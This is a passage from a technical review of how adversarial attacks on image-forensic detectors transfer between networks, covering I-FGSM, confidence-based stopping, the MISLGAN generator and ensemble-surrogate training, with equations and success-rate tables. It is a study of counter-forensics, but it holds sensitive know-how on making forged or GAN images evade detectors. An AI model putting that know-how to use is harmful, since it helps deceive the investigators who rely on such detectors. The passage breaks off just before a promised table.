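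Only six of the 32 rates exceed 50%, and the other 26 are all 18.1% or lower. Barni and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples in forensics are generally not transferable. That conclusion depends heavily on how much weight the weaker settings and JSMA are given. The stronger I-FGSM attack transferred in five of the eight pairs, including all four for median filtering, and its three failures all involved resizing.

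Strengthening the attack raised the transfer rate between the two architectures from 18.1% to 82.5% for median filtering, but the rate for resizing stayed at 0.2%. At the stronger setting, Barni and colleagues could see artefacts in smooth parts of the image, even though the PSNR was about 40 dB.

The VISION resizing network misclassified 4.0% of the test patches before any attack, so the 4.9% in the first row may include images it would have missed anyway. The 18.1% for median filtering is more convincing evidence of transfer, because GCnet made no mistakes on those test patches before the attack.

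### Direction, sparse changes and rounding

Resizing attacks built on the RAISE network fooled the VISION network 69.2% of the time, but those built on the VISION network fooled the RAISE network only 0.2% of the time. The two networks have the same architecture, and the attacks changed the pixels by the same amount in both directions. Barni and colleagues suggest that the features a network learns depend partly on its training photographs, but they leave the question to future work.

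The RAISE photographs are uncompressed, while those from VISION are high-quality JPEGs, and this difference could affect whether attacks transfer. A resizing detector trained on VISION could come to rely on damage to the grid left by JPEG compression. An attack that hid this damage would have no effect on a detector trained on RAISE, whose photographs never had a grid. An attack on the ordinary interpolation trace could still fool both detectors.

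Another possible explanation is a difference in gradient size, which can make transfer one-sided. The JSMA results slightly support this, since the only target JSMA regularly fooled was the same VISION resizing network, whose decisions may simply have been easy to change. The images could also have contributed, as the two tests evidently used different patches. The RAISE resizing network was 97.6% accurate on the patches for one direction and 99.6% accurate on those for the other.

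Attacks on median-filtering detectors transferred well in both directions. Barni and colleagues think this is because the task is easy. A 5×5 median filter changes an image so distinctively that a shallow network and a deep one probably learn similar features from it.

Apart from that one target, JSMA never transferred more than 1.6% of the time. The authors attribute this to overfitting, because the attack is confined to the source network's most sensitive pixels. In the median-filter tests, the stronger JSMA attack changed the 16,384 pixels in a patch by an average of 0.03 levels, or about 490 levels in total. The largest single change was about 38 levels, so the attack probably relied on only a few dozen pixels. A sign attack changes every pixel, and the small effects can add up on the target even when the two networks' gradients agree in sign at only slightly more than half the pixels,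 whereas JSMA has no effect unless the target happens to be sensitive to the same few pixels.

Barni and colleagues then repeated every experiment with the attacked pixels rounded to whole numbers. Rounding had little effect on transfer and mainly weakened the attacks on the source network. *Pixel-domain Adversarial Examples Against CNN-based Manipulation Detectors* (Tondi, 2018) also found that rounding tends to cancel the small changes made by existing attacks, and proposed an attack that works directly with whole-number pixel values. Bas reports that rounding has the same effect on attacks against ordinary image classifiers, so the problem is not limited to forensics.

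At the weaker setting, the largest I-FGSM change was about 0.27 levels, so rounding removes most of the attack. At the stronger setting, a shift of 2.55 levels rounds to 3 and the attack survives. Rounding therefore mainly removed attacks that had hardly transferred even without it. An ordinary image file cannot store the changes behind the weaker I-FGSM column, so those results are a poor guide to what a forger could do.

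### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Barni and colleagues stopped I-FGSM as soon as the source network's classification changed. At the stronger setting, the largest change to any pixel averaged 2.55 levels, which is exactly one step of a hundredth of the brightness range. Although I-FGSM is iterative, it must therefore have succeeded at the first step almost every time. The weaker setting shows the same pattern with a step a tenth as large.

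There is little reason to expect an image that has only just crossed the source network's boundary to have crossed another network's. In the digit experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, the target's boundary was on average about a fifth further from the digit than the source's. An attack that stopped at the source's boundary would have failed on such a target, even though the two boundaries were close together.

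Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, tested this explanation. Two of the four authors, Tondi and Barni, had also worked on the 2018 study. They point out that popular attack software aims for the least distortion that will fool the source, and so leaves attacked images very close to the boundary. They changed only the stopping rule. If $z_{\text{unaltered}}$ and $z_{\text{edited}}$ are the network's raw scores for its two classes, the attack continues until

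$$z_{\text{unaltered}} - z_{\text{edited}} > c,$$

where $c$ is the confidence the attacker demands. With $c = 0$ this is the old rule. The researchers had first tried simply allowing more distortion, but found that a more heavily changed image did not reliably lie further past the boundary.

They used RAISE and VISION again, with BSnet, GCnet (under the name BC+net) and the object-recognition network VGG-16, and added noise detection as a third task. The table shows the percentage of I-FGSM attacks that transferred under the old rule and at the highest confidence they tried for each pair. It also shows the PSNR of the more confident attack.

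| Edit | Source → target | Stops at boundary | High confidence | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | BSnet (RAISE) → GCnet (RAISE) | 23.2 | 85.4 | 42.9 |
| Median | BSnet (VISION) → GCnet (RAISE) | 2.6 | 84.6 | 42.4 |
| Resizing | BSnet (RAISE) → BSnet (VISION) | 12.8 | 67.2 | 41.7 |
| Resizing | BSnet (RAISE) → GCnet (RAISE) | 0.4 | 83.8 | 31.6 |
| Resizing | BSnet (VISION) → GCnet (RAISE) | 2.0 | 37.4 | 31.2 |
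| Noise | BSnet (RAISE) → BSnet (VISION) | 0.6 | 88.2 | 41.0 |

Barni and colleagues had recorded a transfer rate of 0.2% on the pair in the fourth row. On that pair, the newer attack transferred 66.2% of the time with a PSNR of 41.9 dB, even at a lower confidence than the one in the table. The 2018 attack distorted the images more, with a PSNR of 40.02 dB, but almost never transferred because it didn't go far enough past the boundary. The newer attack went further by taking more steps and recomputing the gradient at each. The same change of rule helped every attack method tested. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest sufficient change, went from 0.4% to 82.4% on this pair at 45.9 dB.

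Higher confidence did not always help. At the highest setting, the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate on the same pair fell from 85.2% to 80.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that some images had moved so far that they crossed the target network's decision boundary a second time, so the network classified them as edited again.

Resizing also remained harder than median filtering. Resizing attacks built on GCnet reached only about 20% on BSnet, apparently because GCnet's gradient nearly vanished and gave the attack no direction to follow. Attacks from the VISION-trained BSnet to GCnet reached 37.4% only at a PSNR of about 31 dB, which is close to changing every pixel by 8/255. So the general claim that forensic attacks do not transfer is false for these networks, but even with a stronger attack, transfer still depends on the type of edit and on which network the attack is built on and which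 it targets.

Even in 2018, the evidence was less uniform than the best-known result suggests. Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, in *Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against CNN-based Image Forgery Detectors*, published that year, used single-step FGSM with a change of one brightness level per pixel, the smallest that survives rounding. They compared four detectors:

- BSnet;
- a classifier based on hand-designed statistics of neighbouring pixels;
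- a shallow CNN that reproduces those statistics and then refines them by training;
- Xception.

All the detectors caught more than 99% of images enlarged by half. After an attack built on BSnet, the hand-designed detector caught 0.02% of those images, the shallow CNN caught none and Xception caught 3.28%. This resizing attack transferred almost perfectly, and it changed the images less than the attack that had failed for Barni and colleagues.

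Median filtering gave the opposite result. With a 7×7 window, the hand-designed detector still caught 99.16% of the attacked images and the shallow CNN 99.96%, although Xception fell to 26.56%. An attack built on the shallow CNN mostly failed even against that network, which still caught 88.2% of the images. Neither edit is therefore easier in general.

One likely reason for the disagreement over resizing is that Gragnaniello and colleagues enlarged the image in both of their resizing settings, while Barni and colleagues shrank theirs. Enlargement inserts pixels that can be predicted almost exactly from their neighbours, and changing a pixel by one level is enough to spoil the prediction. Random noise might therefore have fooled the detectors as well as the attack did. Gragnaniello and colleagues didn't test random noise, so their result may partly reflect how fragile the traces of enlargement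 are, rather than a weakness that the detectors share.

They offered an explanation for the failures. An attacker can restore the statistics of an unaltered image, or change the image just enough to cross one detector's decision boundary. The second approach is easier but may not fool other detectors. To test the first, they trained a generator to undo median filtering while competing against a VGG network, which was not one of the four detectors. After the generator processed the 7×7-filtered images, each detector caught fewer than half of them, and the hand-designed one caught 3.74%.

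### The same network with different classes

Barni and colleagues had tried only two architectures and had never used GCnet as the source. Zhao and Stamm used six and asked more narrowly whether an attack still transfers when the architecture and training images stay the same and only the output classes change.

They started with photographs from 27 camera models and applied three edits (added noise, blurring and median filtering), each at five strengths, which gave 15 kinds of edited patches in addition to the unaltered ones. They trained three versions of each architecture, with two classes (edited and unaltered), four classes (one per edit, plus unaltered) and 16 classes (one per edit and strength, plus unaltered). All three versions include the "unaltered" class, which is the one the attacker wants. In principle, merging the 16-class network's 15 edited classes would turn it into a two-class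 detector, so perfect networks would agree completely about which images are unaltered.

For each of the 18 networks, Zhao and Stamm attacked 6,000 edited patches and tested the attacked patches on the other two networks with the same architecture. With six architectures, three source networks per architecture and two targets per source, this makes 36 transfers for each attack method.

The two methods were I-FGSM and MISLGAN, a generator attack that Chen, Zhao and Stamm had designed in *Mislgan* to make a photograph appear to come from a different camera model. MISLGAN had fooled the camera-identification network it attacked 98% of the time. In the original version, according to Stamm's slides, a program first discards two thirds of the colour values, leaving what a sensor with a colour filter mosaic would have recorded. The generator then fills in the missing values with the traces of the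 chosen camera. Zhao and Stamm left out the mosaic step because they wanted to remove the traces of editing.

The training adds a third network to the GAN's generator and discriminator, a forensic classifier that is already trained and stays fixed. The generator learns to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \alpha \mathcal{L}_p + \beta \mathcal{L}_c + \gamma \mathcal{L}_a.$$

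The first, $\mathcal{L}_p$, is the mean absolute difference in pixel values, which limits visible damage. The second, $\mathcal{L}_c$, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forensic classifier assigns to "unaltered". It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. The third, $\mathcal{L}_a$, falls as the discriminator's score for the output moves toward "real". Because the sum includes only one classifier, the generator can reduce $\mathcal{L}_c$ through any change that raises that classifier's probability of "unaltered", whether or not the output resembles a real photograph in other respects.

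I-FGSM did not transfer in any of the 36 cases. The table gives MISLGAN's average success rates in per cent, with the rates against the source networks on the diagonal.

| Attack built on | Tested on 2 classes | Tested on 4 classes | Tested on 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes | 79 | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 classes | 11.1 | 93 | 5.9 |
| 16 classes | 25.9 | 21.4 | 91 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely between architectures. The attack on the four-class VGG-19 network succeeded on 97% of patches, and 52.5% of the attacked patches also fooled the two-class VGG-19. The transferability score is therefore 0.525/0.97 = 0.541. The same attack fooled the 16-class VGG-19 26% of the time, for a score of 0.268. Only four of the 36 scores are above 0.5, and 22 are below 0.1.

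The highest published score, 0.588, is for a MISLGAN attack transferred from the 16-class DenseNet to the two-class one. This score is incorrect because it was calculated by dividing by I-FGSM's success rate on the source network instead of MISLGAN's. The correct score is 0.535/0.94 = 0.569, which is still the highest.

Attacks on the 16-class networks transferred best on average. This may be because a network that must distinguish weak from strong blurring uses more of the evidence, so an attack has to clean up more of the image to fool it. TransferNet does not fit this explanation, since the attack on its 16-class version never fooled either of the other versions.

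### The uniform zero

Zhao and Stamm do not explain why I-FGSM failed in every case, and the explanations that fit other tests do not fit this one well. The attack did not stop at the decision boundary, since it ran for a hundred steps and its published equation contains no stopping rule.

A lack of shared features doesn't fully explain the zero success rates either, because even an attack with no effect on the target should appear to succeed on the edited images that the target already misses. The two-class DenseNet misclassified 1.87% of patches before any attack. If only a tenth of those errors were edited patches classified as unaltered, about ten of the 6,000 attacked patches should have passed too. The 16-class versions of DenseNet and TransferNet were wrong about a third of the time. Many of those errors must have been confusions between two strengths of the same edit, but some were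 presumably edited patches classified as unaltered. Rounding in the published tables could hide a few successes, but 36 zeros still suggest that the attack made edited patches easier to detect.

The attacks may have failed to transfer because the other networks detected them as added noise. Noise was one of the three edits, with a standard deviation as low as 0.5, so all 18 networks had learned to treat even faint noise as a sign of manipulation. I-FGSM adds a faint, noise-like pattern to the whole image. The pattern is shaped to fool the source network, but other networks may detect it as noise. The four-class networks could test this, since they have a class for noise, but the paper reports only the share of attacked patches that each network called unaltered. Li and colleagues' results are some evidence against this explanation. Their detectors had been trained specifically to find noise,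 yet I-FGSM attacks with high enough confidence still transferred between them 88.2% of the time. A mistake in processing the attacked images would also produce zeros everywhere, and that remains possible until someone repeats the experiment.

The MISLGAN results are more informative, but they don't separate the effect of different classes from the effect of retraining alone. Zhao and Stamm trained every network from scratch and had no pair with the same classes for comparison. Zhao and colleagues, who developed their ensemble-trained attack in response to these early findings, later supplied something close to one. They tested MISLGAN on what appear to be the same 18 target networks, since the accuracies all match. This time they built each attack on a network with the same architecture and classes as the target, but trained on different photographs.

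These attacks succeeded 45% of the time on average, compared with 4.5% to 26% when the classes changed. Changing the classes therefore seems to reduce transfer more than retraining on new photographs does, which gives some support to Zhao and Stamm's suggestion that designers could use class definitions as a defence. The comparison is inexact because the later study may have prepared the generator's training images differently.

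The size of the effect depends on the architecture. With TransferNet, MISLGAN transferred every time between networks trained on different photographs, but at most 0.8% of the time between networks trained on different sets of classes. With PHNet, an attack built on the four-class network failed completely against a four-class network trained on other photographs, while an attack built on the 16-class version fooled the four-class one 49% of the time.

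## How does training against several detectors make an attack transfer?

In the early tests, each attack was designed to fool one source network, and most of the attacked images fooled no others. In 2021, researchers at Drexel University trained attack generators against many forensic CNNs at once in two studies. Zhao and colleagues attacked detectors of editing, and Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Making Generated Images Hard To Spot*, attacked detectors of GAN images. When the attacker had no network with the target's architecture, both attacks still succeeded about three times in four on average, though they fooled some networks almost every time and others hardly ever.

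### The intersection argument

Each detector classifies one region of the space of possible images as authentic. Two accurate detectors agree about nearly all real photographs, but the boundaries of their authentic regions can differ considerably in parts of the space that contained no training images. An attack trained against one detector may therefore produce an image that only that detector classifies as authentic. To fool several detectors, the image must lie where all their authentic regions overlap. Both studies argue that if the detectors used to train the attack are diverse, this overlap probably lies inside an unseen detector's authentic region as well.

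Suppose an edit leaves several separate traces, and each detector flags an image if it finds any trace it has learned to use. To fool all the surrogates, an attack must remove every trace that at least one of them uses. It then fools the target too, unless the target uses a trace that all the surrogates ignore. If each surrogate independently has a 30% chance of using a given trace, the chance that at least one of $S$ surrogates uses it is $1 - 0.7^S$, which is 30% for one surrogate, 66% for three and 97% for ten. But surrogates with the same architecture, training photographs or pretraining are likely to all ignore some of the same traces, and for those traces ten surrogates are no better than one.

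The gradient calculation leads to a similar conclusion for small steps. Suppose every detector's gradient is the sum of a common part of length $c$ and a private part of length $\nu$, with all these parts at right angles to one another. An attack along the average of $S$ surrogate gradients keeps the whole common part, while the private parts partly cancel and shrink to $\nu/\sqrt{S}$. The cosine between the attack and the target's gradient is then

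$$\cos\theta = \frac{c^2}{\sqrt{c^2 + \nu^2/S}\,\sqrt{c^2 + \nu^2}}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $\nu = 3$, the cosine is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.18 for four and 0.22 for nine. Adding more surrogates can never raise it above 0.32, because they contain no information about the target's private part. Any component the surrogates share with each other but not with the target also survives the averaging and lowers this limit further.

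*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in which an attack trained against several detectors failed to transfer. The attack was MI-FGSM, an iterative sign attack with momentum, run against three deepfake detectors built on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B4. On 713 low-quality images, it fooled them 99.4%, 100% and 98.9% of the time, so at least 98% of the images must have fallen in all three authentic regions. But a detector built on a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image instead of sliding small filters over it, classified only 6.8% of the images as real. The three detectors used to train the attack were all CNNs, and what they had in common evidently helped little against a transformer.

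The argument also wrongly assumes that the attacked image is a typical point in the overlap. Penalising distortion moves the optimiser's solution towards the edge of the overlap, where the image only just fools every surrogate. Such an image may well fail to fool an unseen network, for the same reason that attacks which stopped at a single network's boundary failed.

### The generator's loss

Zhao and colleagues keep the three-part loss of MISLGAN, the single-classifier attack from the previous section, but replace its one classification penalty with a weighted sum over $S$ surrogates:

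$$\mathcal{L}_G = \alpha \mathcal{L}_p + \gamma \mathcal{L}_a - \sum_{s=1}^{S} \beta_s \ln p_s.$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability that surrogate $s$ assigns to "unaltered", and $-\ln p_s$ is its cross-entropy penalty. If every weight is 1, the sum of these penalties is the negative logarithm of the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_S$, so a single low probability makes the sum large. Suppose two surrogates assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The sum is 4.62. If both assign 0.5, the sum is only 1.39, although the average probability is the same. The loss therefore favours images that partly fool every surrogate over images that fool one completely and another hardly at all. The gradient with respect to a surrogate's raw score for "unaltered" is proportional to $1 - p_s$, so at each stage of training the surrogates that the generator does not yet fool have the most influence.

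The two studies compute the distortion penalty $\mathcal{L}_p$ against different reference images. Zhao and colleagues compare the generator's output with the photograph before it was edited, so the penalty also trains the generator to reverse the edit's effect on the pixels. A GAN image has no earlier version, so Zhao and Stamm compare the output with the GAN image itself, and the penalty only limits how much the generator changes it.

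The surrogates stay fixed during training, so a generator trained only to fool them could learn to produce images that all of them accept but no camera would produce. The discriminator behind the adversarial penalty $\mathcal{L}_a$ keeps learning, so it can penalise new traces that the generator leaves. Zhao and colleagues describe this penalty as a cross-entropy but print it as $\ln(1 - D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's score for "unaltered". Both versions fall as $D$ rises, but the printed one gives the generator almost no gradient when $D$ is near zero. Zhao and Stamm leave out the discriminator and use only the other two terms.

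The number of surrogates also affects how much the attack changes the image. Zhao and colleagues gave every term the same weight, so fifteen surrogates can outweigh the distortion penalty much more than three can. The mean PSNR was 54.64 dB with three surrogates, one of them the target itself, and 47.12 dB with the larger ensembles, which corresponds to a typical pixel change about 2.4 times as large. Some of the benefit of a larger ensemble may therefore come simply from a stronger attack.

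### The attack on editing detectors

Zhao and colleagues targeted six architectures, each trained with two, four and 16 classes, which gave the same 18 kinds of target as the study of class definitions. They set aside a tenth of their photographs for testing and split the rest at random into two halves. They trained the investigator's networks on one half and the attacker's surrogates and generator on the other. The same 70 cameras supplied both halves, so both sides had access to each camera's traces. This mismatch was much milder than the one between RAISE and VISION in the 2018 tests, where the cameras and the compression differed too.

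Because a graphics card could not hold all 18 surrogates at once, the researchers trained one generator against the 15 surrogates that were not VGG-19 networks and used it to attack the 15 corresponding targets. For the VGG-19 targets, they trained another generator against three VGG-19 and three MISLnet surrogates. To imitate an attacker who does not know the target's architecture, they removed surrogates with that architecture from the ensemble, which left 12 surrogates for most targets and 15 for VGG-19.

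The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, on 45,000 edited patches.

| What the attacker lacks | 2 classes | 4 classes | 16 classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 96 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| The investigator's photographs | 98 | 85 | 87 | 90 |
| The photographs and one strength of each edit | 89 | 75 | 63 | 76 |
| The photographs and the architecture | 89 | 71 | 68 | 76 |

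When the architecture was unknown, the attack's average success rate was 95% on VGG-19, 90% on TransferNet, 88% on MISLnet, 80% on PHNet, 60% on DenseNet and 44% on SRNet. The rates also varied widely within an architecture. The attack fooled the two-class SRNet 85% of the time and the four-class SRNet 3% of the time. It fooled the four-class DenseNet on 77% of patches and the 16-class DenseNet on 9%.

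Removing the target's architecture from the ensemble did not always make the attack worse. The attack fooled VGG-19 slightly more often with 15 surrogates of other architectures (95%) than with six that included its own (93%). Success against the four-class DenseNet rose from 31% to 77% after the researchers removed the DenseNet surrogates. By the intersection argument, success should have fallen, because fewer surrogates leave a larger overlap, with more room for images that the target would catch. The result must depend on where in the overlap a particular training run ends. Zhao and colleagues report one figure per target and no spread over repeated runs, so some of these differences could be chance.

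In the test with missing strengths, the attacker trained on only four of the five strengths of each edit. The attack succeeded on 74% of patches with an unseen edit strength and 76% of patches overall, so it worked almost as well on unseen strengths as on familiar ones. But success on the familiar strengths also fell, from about 90% to about 76%. The rate dropped from 100% to 35% on the 16-class MISLnet, while it barely changed on TransferNet and PHNet. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some architectures are more sensitive than others to the strengths in the training data. Retraining all the surrogates and the generator may also have contributed to the drop.

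### What each ingredient added

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with different training photographs several times, removing parts of the method. The figures are again average success rates in per cent.

| How the generator trained | 2 classes | 4 classes | 16 classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate with the target's architecture and classes (MISLGAN) | 53 | 32 | 50 | 45 |
| Three surrogates with the target's architecture, one per class definition | 83 | 53 | 68 | 68 |
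| Full ensemble, unpaired images | 91 | 74 | 69 | 78 |
| Full ensemble, paired images | 98 | 85 | 87 | 90 |

Switching from surrogates of one architecture to the full ensemble helped most on SRNet, where success rose from 53% to 93% with two classes, from 21% to 97% with four and from 1% to 78% with 16. The paper attributes these gains to the diversity of the architectures. But for every target except VGG-19, the switch also increased the number of surrogates from three to 15, and possibly the distortion. For VGG-19, the number rose from three to six, and the average success rate rose only from 87% to 93%. Isolating the effect of diversity would require comparing, for example, three surrogates of one architecture with three of different architectures. On the 16-class DenseNet, switching to the full ensemble lowered success from 71% to 64%.

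The generator also trains on paired images. Each batch contains every edited patch together with the unaltered patch it came from, aligned pixel for pixel. The two have the same content, so the generator can learn only from the forensic difference between them. Without pairing, the average fell by 12 points, mostly because of DenseNet (65% to 28%) and VGG-19 (93% to 73%). SRNet lost only three points. This test, too, changed two things at once. The researchers had no matching originals, so they had to measure distortion from the edited patch, and training no longer rewarded the generator for reversing the edit.

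Pairing works only for edits that leave every pixel in its place, such as added noise, blurring and median filtering, which were the only edits in the experiment. Resizing moves pixels, and it was the edit on which the attacks of Barni and colleagues failed in 2018. Zhao and colleagues expect their attack to transfer less well to edits that change an image's shape.

The discriminator was tested only in the white-box setting, so its effect on transfer is unmeasured. Removing it lowered the average success rate from 98% to 92%. Nearly all of the loss was on two-class networks, and success against the two-class SRNet fell from 96% to 53%. A standard GAN, with a discriminator of the target's architecture but no trained forensic classifier, reached 14%. The surrogates therefore account for most of the attack's success in the white-box setting.

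### The attack on synthetic-image detectors

Zhao and Stamm trained eight CNNs to separate real images from GAN images, once on faces and once on objects. Five were familiar architectures, one was PHNet, and the other two, which they call Image CNN and CamID CNN, came from earlier work on image forensics and camera identification. The fakes came from seven GANs in all. For objects, they trained both the detectors and the attack generator on images from only one of these, ProGAN, and tested on images from six.

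For the zero-knowledge test, they trained a generator against all the networks except the target and Xception, which was too large to include as a surrogate. The attack on Xception therefore used seven surrogates, and the attack on every other target used six. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

| Target | Faces, white-box | Faces, unseen | Objects, white-box | Objects, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
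| Xception | 100.0 | 91.1 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 24.4 | 95.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet | 97.1 | 87.3 | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| MISLnet | 99.4 | 39.8 | 92.7 | 25.0 |
| PHNet | 94.9 | 91.6 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| SRNet | 88.1 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 8.5 |
| Image CNN | 94.3 | 86.7 | 80.6 | 60.4 |
| CamID CNN | 94.3 | 91.2 | 93.1 | 99.1 |
| Mean | 93.7 | 75.1 | 91.6 | 70.3 |

For faces, the attack success rate was above 86% against six detectors and below 40% against the other two, MISLnet and ResNet-50, so the average of 75.1% is not close to the rate for any detector. Without those two, the average rises to 89.5%. For objects, the average rises to 88.2% without MISLnet and SRNet.

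On three target networks, the attack did better when the generator had never seen the target than when it had trained directly against it (the white-box setting). This is likely because the attack on unseen networks distorted the images more. For faces, the mean PSNR fell from 48.95 dB in the white-box setting to 40.46 dB, and for objects it fell from 53.21 to 41.27 dB, which means the typical pixel change was roughly 2.7 times as large for faces and four times as large for objects.

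The 24.4% success rate on ResNet-50 may reflect almost no transfer. That detector was 78.3% accurate on faces before any attack. The test set held equal numbers of real and generated images, so if the detector's errors were evenly divided between them, it already missed 21.7% of the fakes. The attack would then have succeeded on only about 3% of the fakes that the detector had detected before. The gradient attacks in the same study all scored between 18% and 20% on this network, which is about what an attack with no effect would score.

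The surrogates and targets also appear to have been trained on the same images. Zhao and Stamm describe separate training sets for the detectors and the attack, but the attack's set contains only GAN images, and training a detector also requires real ones. The surrogates were evidently the other seven detectors, all trained on the detectors' set. If so, the attacker in this test lacks the target's architecture but has its training data. Zhao and colleagues' attack on editing detectors had neither and averaged 76%, though on different tasks and with at least twice as many surrogates for most targets.

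### The comparison with gradient attacks

Zhao and Stamm compared their generator with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack at similar levels of distortion. Against face detectors in the white-box setting, PGD succeeded 92.9% of the time and the generator 93.7%. Against unseen face detectors, PGD succeeded 6.5% of the time, and FGSM and Carlini-Wagner 10% or less. On unseen object detectors, PGD averaged about 60%, FGSM 45% and Carlini-Wagner 47.9%. The paper lists the Carlini-Wagner average as 52.7%, but that is the entry for the last of the eight networks repeated.

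These baselines were at a disadvantage because the researchers built each gradient attack using only one detector, while they trained the generator on six or seven together. The comparison did not include a gradient attack on the detectors' summed loss or a generator trained against a single detector, so it cannot separate the effect of using several surrogates from the effect of using a generator.

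Later work partly supplies the second of these. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called Tricker against one detector at a time. Its classification penalty is mathematically the same cross-entropy, but with only one surrogate. The detector Tricker had trained against detected an average of 0.71% of the fakes. Other detectors averaged 68%, compared with about 90% before any attack. Transfer also depended heavily on direction. GramNet detected 6% of the fakes that Tricker had altered to fool a detector called RINE, but RINE detected 96% of those altered to fool GramNet. Two gradient attacks designed for transfer did better than Tricker on unseen detectors, which detected 46% and 51% of the fakes. Using a generator is therefore not enough to make an attack transfer. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacks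 on such detectors, likewise found that a single surrogate works only when it belongs to the target's architecture family.

*ARMOR++* suggests that using several surrogates is not sufficient either, since gradient attacks on three CNNs fooled the unseen transformers on at most about 20% of images. This was a harder test than Zhao and Stamm's, which used only CNNs as surrogates and targets.

### Why MISLnet and SRNet resisted

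Zhao and Stamm suggest that the networks on which their attack did poorly could help in designing more resistant detectors. White-box attacks succeeded at least 82.9% of the time on both MISLnet and SRNet, so their resistance to transferred attacks must come from a poor match with the surrogates, not from being hard to attack directly.

One possible cause of this resistance is how the networks' early layers work. MISLnet's first layer computes prediction errors, and SRNet has no pooling in its early layers, so both preserve faint differences between neighbouring pixels that other networks may discard. This cannot be the whole explanation, because each network was among the surrogates in the attack on the other, so the generator had trained against one such network in both cases. SRNet also resisted the attack on objects but was fooled 88.8% of the time on faces, although its design was the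 same. The training images evidently influence which traces a network uses.

MISLnet was also easy to fool in the editing study, with an average attack success rate of 88%, even though the attacker supposedly didn't know its architecture. The discriminator may explain this. Zhao and colleagues built it as a variant of Bayar and Stamm's constrained network, with the same kind of first layer as MISLnet. Their generator therefore trained against a network much like MISLnet even when the ensemble contained no MISLnet surrogates. SRNet had no comparable stand-in and was the most resistant architecture in that study. Zhao and Stamm's attack on synthetic-image detectors had no discriminator, and MISLnet resisted it. Repeating the editing experiment with a different discriminator would test this explanation.

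Zhao and Stamm add that the gradient attacks had difficulty with these networks too, but that is not true of MISLnet on objects. PGD fooled it 64.9% of the time, which is above PGD's own average. FGSM fooled it 52.9% of the time, Carlini-Wagner 43.4%, and the generator 25.0%. A single well-matched source network may have worked better than a compromise among six. MISLnet's object detector may also be sensitive to noise, because gradient attacks spread small changes over the whole image and a filter that computes prediction errors responds to every one of them. PGD also distorted the images somewhat more than the generator did, at 39.1 dB against 41.4 dB. The study did not test random noise of the same strength, which would show how much of PGD's success depends on the direction of the changes.

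### How transfer grows with the number of surrogates

The most extensive measurements come from ordinary image classifiers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked between one and 64 of them together and tested the images on seven others. With $T$ surrogates, the success rate closely followed

$$\text{ASR} = a \log T + C,$$

so each doubling of the ensemble added about the same number of points. The gain over the whole range was more than 30 points on some classifiers. At 30 points, each of the six doublings adds five, and another 30 would take 4,096 surrogates. With small ensembles, the result depended strongly on which networks happened to be included.

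Liu and colleagues also prove that if the surrogates are independent draws from the same population as the target, the attack's average loss over that population approaches the lowest possible value as the number of surrogates, $T$, grows, with a gap proportional to $1/T$. For the cross-entropy loss, the expected gap is about $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values in the image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so the formula gives a gap of more than 1,000 with 64 surrogates, while the losses they measured lay between 0 and about 10. The theorem supports the direction of the trend but can't be used to predict its size. They acknowledge that their classifiers were not independent draws, because all had trained on ImageNet. A forensic attacker is in a worse position, since an investigator's private detector may come from a different population.

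Large ensembles also have what Liu and colleagues call gradient conflict. As they added surrogates, the gradients increasingly cancelled, until their average was close to zero and a standard momentum attack stopped making progress. The logarithmic law held only for methods that reduce this conflict, although the momentum attack also improved somewhat with more surrogates. The gradients of the terms summed in the generator's loss could cancel in the same way.

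Memory limits forced both Drexel studies to leave networks out. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports a way around this for ordinary classifiers. Attacking four surrogates at once succeeded 45.2% of the time on average, and attacking three succeeded 40.6% of the time. Selecting three of the four at each step also reached 45.2%, and selecting two reached 44.4% with about 60% of the memory. The variety of the whole pool therefore seems to matter more than the number of networks used at each step.

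For forensic detectors, the evidence covers only small ensembles. In *ARMOR++*, Korgialas and colleagues removed EfficientNet-B4 from their three surrogates, and attack success on the unseen vision transformer fell from 44.3% to 42.1%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, so the third surrogate may have added nothing. All the surrogates and targets also started from ImageNet pretraining, which could make transfer look easier than it would be against an independently trained target.

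Which networks are in the ensemble can matter far more. *TIGA* (2026), an attack that intervenes while an image is being generated, compared ensembles of three surrogates that shared two members, one of them a ResNet-50. With EfficientNet as the third, the attack fooled three unseen detectors 68.4%, 86.3% and 49.1% of the time. With DeiT, a vision transformer, as the third, the rates were 47.2%, 67.0% and 22.2%. Replacing one surrogate therefore changed the success rates by 19 to 27 percentage points. The better third member, EfficientNet, is a CNN like ResNet-50, so adding a less similar architecture does not always improve transfer more.

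## Which other training methods increase transfer, and by how much?

An attack that takes many steps against one network can overfit to it. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated more than a hundred published attacks on object classifiers, most of them with a ResNet-50 as the source and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Single-step FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images, while ten steps of I-FGSM fooled it on 99.6%. But on seven other undefended networks, FGSM averaged 28.5% and I-FGSM 19.6%.

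Later methods are designed to keep the attack from depending on details of the source network. The table gives success rates (%) for attacks built on the ResNet-50. VGG-16 is a CNN, ViT is a vision transformer, and the last column gives the average over the seven networks. Every method after the first uses momentum.

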